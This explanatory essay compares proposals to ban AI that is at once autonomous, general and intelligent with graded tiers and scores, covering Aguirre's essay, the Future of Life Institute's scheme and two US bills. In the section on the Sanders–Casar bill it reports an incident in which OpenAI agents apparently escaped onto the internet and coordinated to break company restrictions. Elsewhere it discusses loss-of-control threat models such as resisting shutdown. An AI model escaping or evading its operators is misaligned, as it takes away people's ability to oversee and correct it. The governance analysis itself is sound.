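# Banning a combination of AI properties: sharp cutoffs and graded risk scores compared

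## What does it mean to ban only the combination of three AI properties?

Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) would ban only systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at the same time. A system with only two of these properties, however extreme, would stay legal. Other proposals would increase a developer's obligations with each property, in steps or along a continuous scale, instead of setting a single cutoff. Both approaches use the same three properties and respond to much the same worry, that people could lose control of very capable systems.

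Much of the vocabulary comes from two texts of early 2025. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) is a short policy proposal by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), published a month later, is a long essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Institute, who presents the views in it as his own.

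Both texts redefine "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI at a human level. Aguirre objects that people's abilities differ too much for there to be a single human level, and that machine abilities are uneven. The systems of early 2025 were far better than people at rapid arithmetic but worse at abstract reasoning. He also mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion in revenue. He and the Institute instead read the letters as "autonomous general intelligence" and define each of the three words separately.

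### The three properties

Under the Institute's definition, a system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots qualify. Image classifiers and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, do not, because they mostly supply information and a person decides what to do with it.

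Aguirre's definition is slightly wider, because it also counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it so. This matters for language models, because programmers can turn one into an agent by adding software that lets it use tools and work through a task step by step. Under the Institute's wording, a bare chat model is weak in autonomy until somebody adds that software, whereas under Aguirre's it might already count as strong, although he too gives GPT-4 as a non-example.

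A strongly general system has a wide scope of application, performs tasks it was not specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, as does MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and dozens of video games. Self-driving cars and image generators do not, nor does AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

In this scheme, intelligence means competence at tasks. A system must match human experts at whatever it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold passes on the basis of one task. GPT-4 and Apple's voice assistant Siri fail, while o3, a later OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, passes. A test Aguirre cites gives a rough idea of where the line falls. On a set of PhD-level science questions where human experts average 70%, GPT-4o (a successor of GPT-4)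 scored 56% and o3 scored 88%.

Put side by side, the published classifications look like this. A dash means that neither text rates the system on that property.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | strong | not strong | – |
| Trading bot | strong | – | – |
| AlphaFold | not strong | not strong | strong |
| GPT-4 | not strong | strong | not strong |
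| MuZero | – | strong | strong |
| o3 | not strong (implied) | strong | strong |

The entry for o3's autonomy follows from the Institute counting o3 as strong in two properties, generality and intelligence. No system in the table has all three properties, and the Institute wrote in February 2025 that only humans did.

These examples are dated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026 by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, reports that the deployment of AI agents rose sharply during 2025, that their autonomy rose too, and that this momentum continued into 2026. It describes agents as increasingly autonomous, capable and widely applicable, which means they have moved along all three scales. The table still helps show what the definitions mean, but it is little help in judging which side of the line a current product falls on.

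The definitions also use words of degree such as "many-step", "significant" and "wide". Aguirre describes independence of action as a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents. Somebody therefore has to choose where "strong" begins, because the scales for autonomy and generality, at least, have no natural break. For intelligence, human experts provide a slightly firmer reference point, though experts differ too.

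### Why the danger might lie where all three meet

Aguirre's central claim is that the most acute risks come from the overlap of the three properties, which he calls the triple intersection.

A top chess engine is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. No human player could predict its moves (a player who could would beat it), but it will never do anything except play chess. Generality removes that limit. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it gained many abilities that its makers had neither intended nor foreseen, so even the kinds of behaviour to expect from a general system are uncertain. If such a system only answers questions, a person still decides whether to act on the answers. An autonomous system acts without that person. If it is also much more capable than the people supervising it, they can no longer check its work in any useful way. As an extreme case, Aguirre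 imagines a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than he does.

People keep some control over a system that lacks one of the three properties. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on the road. A very capable general system that only answers questions leaves any action to its users. A personal assistant that is general and autonomous but not very intelligent can do only limited damage, and people can correct it. Aguirre wants the law to reflect this difference. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they pay for harm whether or not anyone proves negligence. Developers of a system that lacks one of the properties could claim a "safe harbour", which would subject them only to ordinary fault-based liability.

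Aguirre also makes an economic argument. People are so far the only workers who combine the three properties, and he thinks an AI that combined them would let a company replace an employee outright, whereas a lesser system would only make the employee more productive. He would keep developing everything short of the combination, which he calls "Tool AI", and expects that humanity would lose surprisingly little by forgoing the combination itself.

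He accepts that systems outside the intersection can still be dangerous, and expects those with two strong properties to take major effort to manage. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. The chainsaw can maim its owner, but it is not dangerous in the same way. He would also put an AI with expert knowledge of virology under closer scrutiny, even if it were narrow and passive. Any rule that looks only at the three properties would miss the danger of such a system, which comes from its subject matter.

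Aguirre also acknowledges that the three properties are not fully separate. He writes that pushing very hard on any one of them tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If he is right, a company could set out to build a highly capable question-answering system, which would be permitted, and end up with one that a software wrapper could turn into a prohibited system.

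The idea has spread beyond the Institute. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims from an international meeting of scientists, also presents AGI as the intersection of all three properties. Bengio and colleagues repeat this in the 2026 edition, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and give a robotic lawn mower as an example of a system that is autonomous but lacks the other two properties. This support is not fully independent, because Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute sits on the 2026 steering committee. Both editions also say that risk generally increases with each property, which points away from a single cutoff.

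### "And", "or", tier and score

The same choice between rules comes up outside computing. Suppose a forest warden has to decide when to allow campfires. Fires spread on days that are hot, windy and dry, and the warden calls a day hot above 30 °C, windy above 30 km/h and dry when humidity is below 30%. The warden could choose from at least four rules.

Under an "and" rule, the warden forbids fires only when the day is hot and windy and dry. Under an "or" rule, the warden forbids them when at least one of the three applies. Under a count-based tier, the warden counts how many of the three apply and attaches a requirement to each count: nothing at 0, a bucket of water at 1, a permit at 2, no fire at 3. Under a continuous score, the warden uses the temperature, wind and humidity readings instead of the labels "hot", "windy" and "dry". For example, each degree above 20 °C, each km/h of wind and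 each percentage point of humidity below 60% could add one point, and campers would have to bring one litre of water per point.

| Day | Heat | Wind | Humidity | "And" rule | "Or" rule | Tier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 25 °C | 10 km/h | 60% | allowed | allowed | 0 | 15 |
| Tuesday | 25 °C | 45 km/h | 60% | allowed | forbidden | 1 | 50 |
| Wednesday | 29 °C | 60 km/h | 15% | allowed | forbidden | 2 | 114 |
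| Thursday | 31 °C | 31 km/h | 29% | forbidden | forbidden | 3 | 73 |

On Wednesday a gale blows through bone-dry woods, but the "and" rule allows fires because the temperature is one degree below its limit. On Thursday all three readings are just over their limits, so the rule forbids fires. The tier also ranks Thursday as more dangerous, since it too records only whether each reading passes its limit, not by how much. The score ranks Wednesday as more dangerous. Whether the score is right depends on the points, which the warden made up, since there is no natural basis for treating one degree of heat as equal to one km/h of wind.

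The same four shapes apply to AI. An "and" rule, or conjunctive cutoff, covers only systems that meet all three thresholds. An "or" rule at the same thresholds would also cover AlphaFold, GPT-4 and every self-driving car, which is why hardly anyone who starts from the three properties wants one. The Future of Life Institute proposes tiers based on how many of the properties a system has, so AlphaFold scores 1 and o3 scores 2, with stricter duties at each higher level. Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) combines ten measures, including autonomy and generality, into one continuous score. Chojecki designed it to track progress in AI, not as a legal instrument.

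*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the United States and Britain have put forward bills to ban superintelligent AI. The American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Meeting either condition would be enough.

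### What the two sides disagree about

Under a sharp rule, people can know whether the ban applies to them. A company whose product lacks one of the three properties has no obligations under the ban and need not measure anything further, and most AI systems in use are of that kind. Inspectors and courts also need a prohibition they can apply. Aguirre says that definitions of forbidden development should be "as crisp as possible", while the management of permitted systems will always involve grey areas. A graded rule treats nearly identical systems nearly identically, and developers' obligations grow with the danger instead of all beginning at one threshold. This fits *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), which, despite its categorical title, describes safety concerns as increasing with an agent's autonomy, because the more control people hand over, the more of the system's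 activity falls outside the limits they set. The drawback is that many more developers have to measure, report and argue about numbers.

A sharp cutoff is also harder to define than it sounds. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that AI already in use has the traits the Sanders bill would ban, and that the sponsors' own account shows this. Aguirre concedes that he expects people to disagree about whether or when AGI has arrived under any definition. This is one reason he wants to back up the three properties with limits on computation, which inspectors can count.

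A ban on only the triple combination is simple, and it loses little accuracy if risk jumps when a system gains the third property. If risk instead climbs steadily before that point, the ban will separate systems that are almost equally dangerous. The Institute and Aguirre base their argument on how human control works, not on measured harm. They single out the combination as uniquely dangerous, which suggests a jump, but they also propose tiers that tighten well before it, which suggests a steady climb.

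## What do the published proposals and bills actually prescribe?

The rules Aguirre drafted would allow the triple intersection under some conditions, although his argument about it seems to lead to a ban. The rules appear in the *Appendixes*, the technical supplement to his essay Keep the Future Human. A developer could train a system with all three properties once a national authority had approved a safety plan, and could release it with strong enough evidence of safety. The only outright prohibition depends on how much computation a system uses. The best-known proposal therefore combines a count-based tier for the three properties with a sharp cutoff for computation. The Future of Life Institute had published nearly the same scheme a month earlier.

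### The five tiers

Both schemes have five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. From RT-0 to RT-3, the tier depends on how many of the three properties are strong. RT-4 depends on computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly the additions and multiplications a computer performs. A system falls into RT-4 if its developer used more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train it, or if it uses more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second (FLOP/s) when it runs. The schemes impose the same duties before training but different ones before deployment.

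| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment: Institute, February 2025 | Before deployment: Aguirre, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | no strong property | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| RT-1 | one strong property | nothing | safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming | depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | two strong properties | registration with a national authority | approved assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level | approved safety case showing the same, plus independent audits with red-teaming |
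| RT-3 | three strong properties | approval of a safety and security plan | certified formal verification of cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and robustness to malicious use | safety case guaranteeing that the risk is below an authorised level, plus the Institute's four specifications and alignment with human values |
| RT-4 | more than 10²⁷ FLOP for training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running | prohibited | prohibited | prohibited |

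In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find out how it fails. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. At RT-2, both schemes require a separate approval in every country where people can use the system.

Aguirre's version is looser than the Institute's at RT-1 and stricter at RT-2. The Institute would audit every RT-1 system, a tier that includes AlphaFold, self-driving cars and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that could attempt almost anything but made many mistakes. Aguirre would make audits depend on how risky the product is and what people use it for. At RT-2, he adds independent audits to the risk assessment.

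The largest difference is at RT-3, where the Future of Life Institute requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification in every possible case. For an AGI, the proof would have to show that the system will never resist being turned off. In *Engineering the future*, chapter 9 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre notes that engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs. A large neural network is far beyond that. The Institute describes such networks as unverifiable, but hopes that AI will soon write provable code to replace them. In practice, its RT-3 requirement bans any AGI built with present methods.

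In his appendix, Aguirre uses a safety case instead of the proof. In chapter nine, he says a guarantee should be a probability and a reason to believe it, as engineers already provide in other safety-critical industries. This standard is still very demanding, but a neural network could in principle meet it.

### Whether the Gate is closed

Aguirre describes the steps to AGI and superintelligence as gates, and writes in *Keep the Future Human* that the Gate "must remain closed to (full) AGI and superintelligence" at the triple intersection. His table requires registration, a safety case and audits at RT-2, which fits his view that systems with two of the properties need major effort to manage. The table is less consistent with a closed Gate, because RT-3 is a procedure for getting an AGI approved.

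One explanation is that nobody can meet the conditions of RT-3 yet. The Institute says that "we have no idea how to control" an AGI. If that is right, no honest safety case could succeed, and the Gate would stay shut until somebody solved the problem. This explanation works for deployment but less well for training, because a developer needs only an approved plan before training. The strong evidence is due only before release, when the system already exists, and an AGI that escapes human control is dangerous even if it is never released. An authority could reject every plan, but nothing in the table requires it to.

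The limit on computation may be what closes the Gate. In the appendices to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre gives an example of a "gate closure" that does not involve the three properties. The US government would start by asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. This would apply to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and operators of large computing clusters would need regular permission from a remote controller to continue. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would later enforce limits agreed between countries. It could lower them as algorithms improved, or raise them if that seemed safe.

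A cluster running at the 10²⁰ FLOP/s limit would take about four months to perform 10²⁷ operations. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, Aguirre counts the computation that went into the larger model toward the small model's total.

Inspectors can measure computation more easily than autonomy, but a limit on computation is only a rough proxy for the three properties. A model that could only forecast the weather would be illegal if it were trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while an AGI trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be eligible for approval.

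The computation limits probably apply to all systems, though the wording of Aguirre's RT-4 adds some doubt. The tier covers "any model that also exceeds" one of the limits, and "also" could mean that a system must have all three strong properties as well. The weather model would then be legal, and the prohibition would be a conjunctive cutoff with computation as an additional condition. But the Institute's version does not contain "also", and Aguirre's gate closure applies to every training run above the limit.

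The chapter and the table also differ on how capable a system has to be. In the table, intelligence is strong once a system matches human experts. In the chapter, Aguirre says that developers could go on building "general systems at human but not superhuman level", and he wants a Gate closure for AGI that is "smarter-than-human". An agent that works alone and is as good as an experienced accountant, lawyer or programmer, but no better than the best of them, is an AGI in RT-3 according to the table, while the chapter might allow developers to keep building it.

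### Strict liability and its safe harbours

Aguirre's liability rules are closer to a pure cutoff that requires all the properties at once. The appendices to Keep the Future Human would classify building or operating a highly general, capable and autonomous system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that American courts have long applied to blasting with explosives. The developer would be strictly liable for any harm. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

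A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through any one of five safe harbours:

- **Low computation.** The threshold would be at least ten times lower than the RT-4 limits, so at most 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for running.
- **Weak.** The system is roughly below human expert level at the tasks for which it is intended.
- **Narrow.** It has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, for which its developer specifically designed and trained it.
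- **Passive.** It has very little ability to act, or to perform complex many-step tasks, without direct human control.
- **Safe.** The developer can prove that it is safe, or a risk analysis shows a negligible level of expected harm.

For most of these, the developer would write a safety case and submit it to an agency or an accredited auditor for approval. For low computation, credible estimates would be enough.

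The safe harbours do not exactly match the definition of the dangerous activity. If a system can complete ten-step tasks by itself but needs a person for anything longer, it is probably not "highly" autonomous, yet its ability to act is not "very limited" either. If the developer never claimed a safe harbour, a court would have to decide which kind of liability applies. Aguirre wants company consortia to work with non-profits and government agencies to write standards that would guide such decisions.

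The safe harbour for weak systems compares a system with experts on its intended tasks, whereas the tier table is based on the tasks the system does best. A general model that its developer intends only for answering customers' emails might therefore count as weak even if it were also an excellent programmer. If somebody found a way to train a true AGI with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its properties would put it in RT-3, but the low-computation harbour would exempt its developer from strict liability.

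### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill defines artificial superintelligence with an "and". According to the full text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a system must have, or be easy to modify so that it has, "all of the characteristics" on a list of three:

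- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

The bill's conditions differ somewhat from Aguirre's three properties. Both include autonomy, but the bill combines generality and intelligence into one requirement about cognitive performance and adds the capacity for self-modification. An expert-level agent that could not modify itself would therefore be an AGI by Aguirre's definition but not superintelligent under the bill. The self-modification condition is loosely worded, though. A system needs only the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape control, so almost any capable programming agent might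 qualify.

However, nothing becomes illegal when a system meets this definition. The bill's duties apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its properties. These developers would have to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. A developer who refused could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

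The programme's staff would give each developer a report on the risks they found, but deployment would not depend on the results. A developer that cooperated fully with the evaluation could legally release a superintelligent system. The definition would affect only the department's advice to Congress, which would include options for preventing or managing superintelligence, even nationalisation.

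An analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on extinction risk from AI, still welcomed the bill in MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, on the grounds that the government would learn essentially everything about the most advanced systems before their release. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Senate had not debated it by June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*.

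### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence outright, and a system would need to meet only one of two criteria to qualify. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed how they described these criteria during September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published early that month, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their definition covered systems that exceed human performance "across most domains" or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

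The later wording is narrower, because a system that only matches human performance no longer meets the cognitive test. It is still unclear which people a system must outperform. Exceeding the average person in most fields is much easier than exceeding the best specialist in each, and only Aguirre and the Institute specify experts.

The cognitive test doesn't mention autonomy in either version. A system that could only answer questions would be illegal if its answers were better than people's in most fields. Aguirre would allow such a system, and lists smart, general and passive "oracles" among the systems that can give society "huge utility". The test for destroying or disempowering humanity comes closer to requiring autonomy, especially in the early version, where the system has to be able to "plan and execute" the act.

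The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. If any one of these is enough, this part of the bill is an "or" rule that could cover systems far below superintelligence. Deception is the clearest case, since a language model can write a convincing lie. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the provision more mildly, as a restriction on certain systems with dangerous capabilities.

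Like Aguirre, the sponsors use computation. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the threshold in the House version at 10²⁵ operations, which the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department had enough staff and had issued safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune systems above that threshold, or deploy any they had not yet released. After that, they would need federal approval to deploy them. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

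Because the ban covers development, it would apply before a system reaches the public. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors cite an incident that became known in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it.

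As of November 2026, the Senate version (S. 5493) and the House version (H.R. 10538) were both in committee. Democrats won control of both chambers that month, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, called for the ban to top the party's agenda, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. But unless this bill and S. 2938 pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump, who opposes such limits, could also veto them. A British bill against superintelligence has even poorer prospects because it is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

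### Four systems under each set of rules

Four hypothetical systems show how much these rules differ. The oracle answers questions better than people can in most fields but cannot act. The expert agent matches human experts in most fields and works alone for weeks. The superhuman agent also works alone and is better than people in most fields. The weather model only forecasts the weather. None can modify itself, and all run well below the FLOP/s limits. The table sets the low-computation threshold in Aguirre's liability rules at 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest he allows. It uses the September 23 definition from the Sanders–Casar bill, without the precursor characteristics and the test for destroying or disempowering humanity.

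| System | Training, FLOP | Aguirre's tiers | Aguirre's liability | Hawley–Blumenthal | Sanders–Casar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 5 × 10²⁶ | RT-2 | fault-based | evaluation | banned |
| Expert agent | 5 × 10²⁵ | RT-3 | fault-based | no duties | paused, then needs approval |
| Superhuman agent | 5 × 10²⁶ | RT-3 | strict | evaluation | banned |
| Weather model | 2 × 10²⁷ | RT-4, prohibited | fault-based | evaluation | paused, then needs approval |

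Aguirre's tiers prohibit only the weather model, which is probably the least dangerous of the four systems. Aguirre warns about exactly this kind of superhuman agent in his essay, yet its developer could still apply for approval. The Sanders–Casar bill bans both the agent and the oracle. Whether banning the oracle is too strict depends largely on how easily someone could turn it into an agent.

### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

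Some of the proposals and bills try to address this by counting the properties a system could easily gain as well as those it already has, though their wording varies.

| Text | Clause | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's tiers | none | – |
| Aguirre's tiers | "can easily be made to perform" | autonomy |
| Aguirre's liability rules | "even under modest modification" | the safe harbour for passive systems |
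| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "can easily be modified to exhibit" | all three characteristics |
| Sanders–Casar summary, early September 2026 | "can easily be modified to exhibit" | human-level cognitive performance |
| Sanders–Casar press release, 23 September 2026 | none | – |

A press release leaves out a lot, so the missing clause does not show that Sanders and Casar dropped it from the bill itself.

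If a programmer could connect the oracle to the internet and other tools in an afternoon, Aguirre's wording of the clause would put it in RT-3 instead of RT-2, and its developer could no longer claim the safe harbour for passive systems. The Institute's wording would leave it in RT-2 until somebody actually connected it.

None of these clauses specifies how much work is "easy" or "modest", or who would be doing it. A change that takes a team at a large AI company a week might be impossible for a customer who can only send the model questions, but it would be much easier for someone who had downloaded the model's weights. Aguirre warns in Keep the Future Human that people can probably remove the built-in safety measures of any powerful system that its developer releases for general use and modification. The same oracle could count as passive while its developer keeps the weights private, and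 as easily made autonomous once the weights are public.

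## How would a score combine the three properties, and where would it disagree with the ban?

A rule that rates each property only as "strong" or "not strong" poorly describes an oracle that somebody could turn into an agent in an afternoon. Rating each property between 0 and 1 could show that such a system is already close to the cutoff. A regulator would then have three ratings for each system but would still need to make one decision, and the usual ways of combining the ratings can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

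### Four formulas

Let A, G and I be a system's ratings from 0 to 1 on autonomy, generality and intelligence, and suppose that "strong" begins at 0.7 for each. The formulas below differ mainly in whether a high rating on one property can make up for a low rating on another.

| Formula | Calculation | Can one property make up for another? |
|---|---|---|
| Count | how many of A, G and I are at least 0.7 | only as a whole: one strong property can replace another |
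| Mean | (A + G + I) / 3 | yes, point for point |
| Product | A × G × I | partly, in proportion |
| Minimum | the smallest of A, G and I | no |

Tiers RT-0 to RT-3 use the count. Under the mean, a gain of 0.1 in generality offsets a loss of 0.1 in autonomy. Under the product, if autonomy halves, generality has to double to keep the score the same. Since no rating can exceed 1, a system with an autonomy of 0.2 cannot score above 0.2. Under the minimum, the only way to raise the score is to raise the weakest property.

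Decision theorists call this feature of a formula its compensability. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a single family of formulas, the generalised means, to vary it. For three ratings the formula is

((Aᵖ + Gᵖ + Iᵖ) / 3)^(1/p)

and the exponent p controls how much a strength can offset a weakness. At p = 1 the result is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the cube root of the product, which ranks systems in the same order as the product itself. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single low rating drags down sharply, and as p falls without limit it becomes the minimum. In the other direction, as p rises without limit, the result approaches the largest rating, which is the score behind an "or" rule. The count does not belong to this family.

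Four invented systems show how much the formulas' results can differ. P is an agent that barely counts as strong on all three properties. Q gets the maximum scores for generality and intelligence, but people still approve some of its more important steps. N works on its own at a very high level in one narrow field, such as breaking into computer networks. W is middling on all three properties.

| System | A | G | I | Count | Mean | Product | Minimum | Triple-intersection ban |
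|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.70 | banned |
| Q | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.60 | allowed |
| N | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.20 | allowed |
| W | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.60 | allowed |

The ban covers only P. The mean and the product both rank Q as clearly the most dangerous of the four systems. N ties with P on the mean but comes last on the product. The count gives N the same score as Q and gives W zero, which carries no duties under the Institute's tiers. If one upgrade raised each of W's properties by 0.1, W would move from the bottom tier to RT-3.

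The ban and the count have one practical advantage over the mean and the product, which is that they depend only on whether each rating passes its threshold. The mean and the product also depend on how the scale is spaced. If a regulator squared every autonomy rating and moved the threshold from 0.7 to 0.49 to match, all systems would keep the same order on autonomy, and the ban would still cover only P. But the means of P and N, which were equal, would become 0.63 and 0.68, so N would now look more dangerous. Safety engineers have had the same problem with their own scores.

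### Why the ban amounts to a minimum

Let t_A, t_G and t_I be the thresholds for the three properties. The ban covers a system when A ≥ t_A, G ≥ t_G and I ≥ t_I. Dividing each rating by its own threshold turns these conditions into A/t_A ≥ 1, G/t_G ≥ 1 and I/t_I ≥ 1. Three numbers are all at least 1 exactly when the smallest of them is at least 1. The ban therefore covers a system if and only if

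min(A/t_A, G/t_G, I/t_I) ≥ 1.

A contour of a score joins systems with equal scores, as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. The boundary of the ban is the contour where this minimum equals 1. P lies exactly on that boundary, Q and W both score 0.86, and N scores 0.29.

The ban sorts systems by danger only if every system it covers is more dangerous than every system it allows. A system rated (0.69, 1, 1) is far more general and intelligent than P and slightly less autonomous, but the ban covers P and allows this system. That is right only if the weakest property, measured against its threshold, determines the danger, so that the small shortfall in autonomy outweighs everything else. If danger follows the mean or the product of the three ratings, the system the ban allows is more dangerous than P.

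The size of the disagreement depends on the formula. The table below shows how much autonomy a system with the highest possible generality and intelligence needs before its score equals P's.

| Formula | Autonomy at which (A, 1, 1) scores as high as P |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.44 |
| Product | 0.34 |
| Mean | 0.10 |

So under the mean, an almost passive oracle gets the same danger score as a borderline AGI. Q scores higher than P even under the harmonic mean (0.82 against 0.70), which a single low rating pulls down sharply. P overtakes Q only when the exponent p falls below about −6.7. Fourati treats −1 to 1 as the sensible range for measuring general intelligence, because stricter formulas depend almost entirely on the worst rating. Danger need not follow the same formula as intelligence, but the ban rests on an unusually strict one.

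If all three properties have the same threshold P, a score based on the geometric or ordinary mean, with its cutoff also at P, would cover every system the ban covers and could only add others. The ban covers a system when its lowest rating reaches P, and the lowest of three ratings never exceeds their geometric mean, which never exceeds their ordinary mean. If systems were spread evenly over all possible ratings, the ban would cover 2.7% of them, a cutoff on the geometric mean 9.4%, and a cutoff on the ordinary mean 12.2%. Real systems are not spread evenly. If Aguirre is right that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, systems with uneven ratings will be rare and the formulas will agree more often than these percentages suggest.

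A drafter worried about Q could lower the autonomy threshold to 0.5, which would raise Q's smallest ratio to 1.2 and bring Q under the ban. But the ban would then also cover a system rated (0.5, 0.7, 0.7), which is weaker than P in one respect and stronger in none. Changing the thresholds moves the corner of the ban's boundary, but the corner remains a right angle.

### Does the weakest property set the danger?

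For loss of control, the assumption is plausible if, as Aguirre argues, people keep some control over any system that lacks one of the properties. This is a strong reason not to use the mean, which would still give 0.67 to a system with perfect generality and intelligence but no autonomy.

It does not settle the choice between the minimum and the product, since both give that system a zero. The two scores differ in cases like P and Q, where no property is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that people lose control only if three things go wrong: the system acts without approval, it finds a route its supervisors did not foresee, and it outwits them when they try to stop it. Treat the ratings for autonomy, generality and intelligence as the chances of these three failures. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three happen is the product, which makes Q (0.60) more dangerous than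 P (0.34). If they overlap completely, so that the least likely failure never happens without the other two, the chance is the minimum, which makes P (0.70) more dangerous than Q (0.60). The ban is right about these two systems only if the failures nearly always happen together.

Q's shortfall in autonomy may not protect anyone very much. Q knows far more than the person who has to approve its important steps, so the approval may be a formality. A system can also have effects through the people who listen to it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) includes a category for systems that affect the world only through human intermediaries, and it rates the 2022 version of ChatGPT above the Go program AlphaGo on this dimension because ChatGPT's replies can influence what people think and decide. So the minimum is most convincing when one property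 is close to zero, and less convincing just below the threshold, where a cutoff has to separate one system from the next.

Misuse fits the minimum much worse, because the user can supply what the system lacks. Someone who wants to attack a power grid can provide the goal, approve each step and carry out the physical work, so the system needs little autonomy. It also needs little generality, since one kind of attack is enough. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists kinds of system that might arrive before AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could run sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. N is an example of Cyberwarfare AI, and it has the lowest minimum of the four systems.

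The mean does somewhat better with N but fails with a passive virology model rated, say, (0.1, 0.2, 0.95), whose mean is 0.42, well below that of the mediocre W. Only a formula close to the maximum would put this model near the top, and it would put AlphaFold there too. Aguirre's answer, to assess a narrow system's knowledge separately, seems better than any adjustment to p. His approach also implies that the minimum could be a good guide to loss of control but a poor guide to danger overall.

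### How published schemes grade the properties

Several groups have already worked out scales for some or all of the three properties. Most were not drafting a law, and some avoid combining the scales.

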